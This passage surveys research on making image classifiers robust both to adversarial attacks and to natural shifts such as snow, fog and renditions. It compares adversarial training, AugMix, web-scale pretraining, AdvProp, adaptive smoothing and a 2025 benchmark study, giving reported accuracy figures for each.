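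ImageNet-UA gives some idea of how much it helps to train a network directly against optimised snow. Kang and colleagues set each attack's mildest strength so that a network trained against that attack stays within three points of the about 87% accuracy that ordinary training reaches on unattacked pictures. At the greatest strength, either the network's accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people. Training on worst-case weather can therefore protect a network from moderate versions of that weather, provided that its developers know which attack will be used.

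### What helps with both, and at what cost

AugMix has measured gains against both kinds of failure without reducing ordinary accuracy. Training on a billion Instagram images does much the same. Kang and colleagues found that it raised the score of one large network, ResNeXt-101, from 12.4 to 20.3 against optimised snow and from 14.1 to 26.2 against optimised fog, while ordinary accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.1%. Against per-value pixel attacks, however, the score rose only from 2.5 to 3.0. Web-scale training also gives a network much of its ability to recognise art.

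Mild adversarial training greatly improves protection against attacks with a small loss of ordinary accuracy. With an overall budget of 600, it raised the mean score on unseen attacks from 14.0 to 40.0 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 points. A budget of 2,400 raised the score to 50.7 but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 10 points. The benefits of adversarial training are less dependable under natural shift. They are strongest for renditions and nearly identical video frames, and they may come with greater reliance on backgrounds.

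However, training on adversarial examples doesn't have to reduce accuracy on shifted pictures. AdvProp trains a network on ordinary and adversarial pictures together, with separate normalisation settings for each. Taori and colleagues report that an AdvProp network had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points. This is good evidence that training on adversarial examples can help a network classify renditions, but it doesn't show that the network withstands attacks.

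Another option is to combine an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested a combination called adaptive smoothing, which was 95.2% accurate on ordinary pictures, 79.1% on shifted ones, 69.5% under pixel attack and 46.7% on average under six unfamiliar attacks. The single network that did best under pixel attack was 70.8% accurate there, but only 76.0% on shifted pictures and 35.8% under the unfamiliar attacks, and it was also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Nobody has shown that the combination works equally well for ImageNet pictures in snow or at night.

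The broadest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), suggests that a good starting network matters too. It covers 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks to six small datasets, all using adversarial training in which each pixel value could change by at most 4/255. It tested each network on ordinary pictures, three kinds of pixel attack, and a mixture of 11 common corruptions that included snow. The networks ranked similarly on all five tests, with an average correlation of 0.795, or 0.850 among the largest networks.

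These correlations don't show that robustness to attacks produces robustness to snow, because only three of the ten pairs of tests compare an attack with corruptions, and the correlations make no allowance for some networks being better classifiers overall. But on two of the datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best network had more than 80% accuracy on all five tests. Convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large labelled collections did best. They also did better with a training loss called TRADES than with standard adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty when a network's predictions differ between a picture and its attacked version. A classifier can withstand both pixel attacks and simulated corruptions if it starts from a strong pretrained network, the task is fairly easy and the pixel budget is small, but the tests didn't include optimised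 snow.
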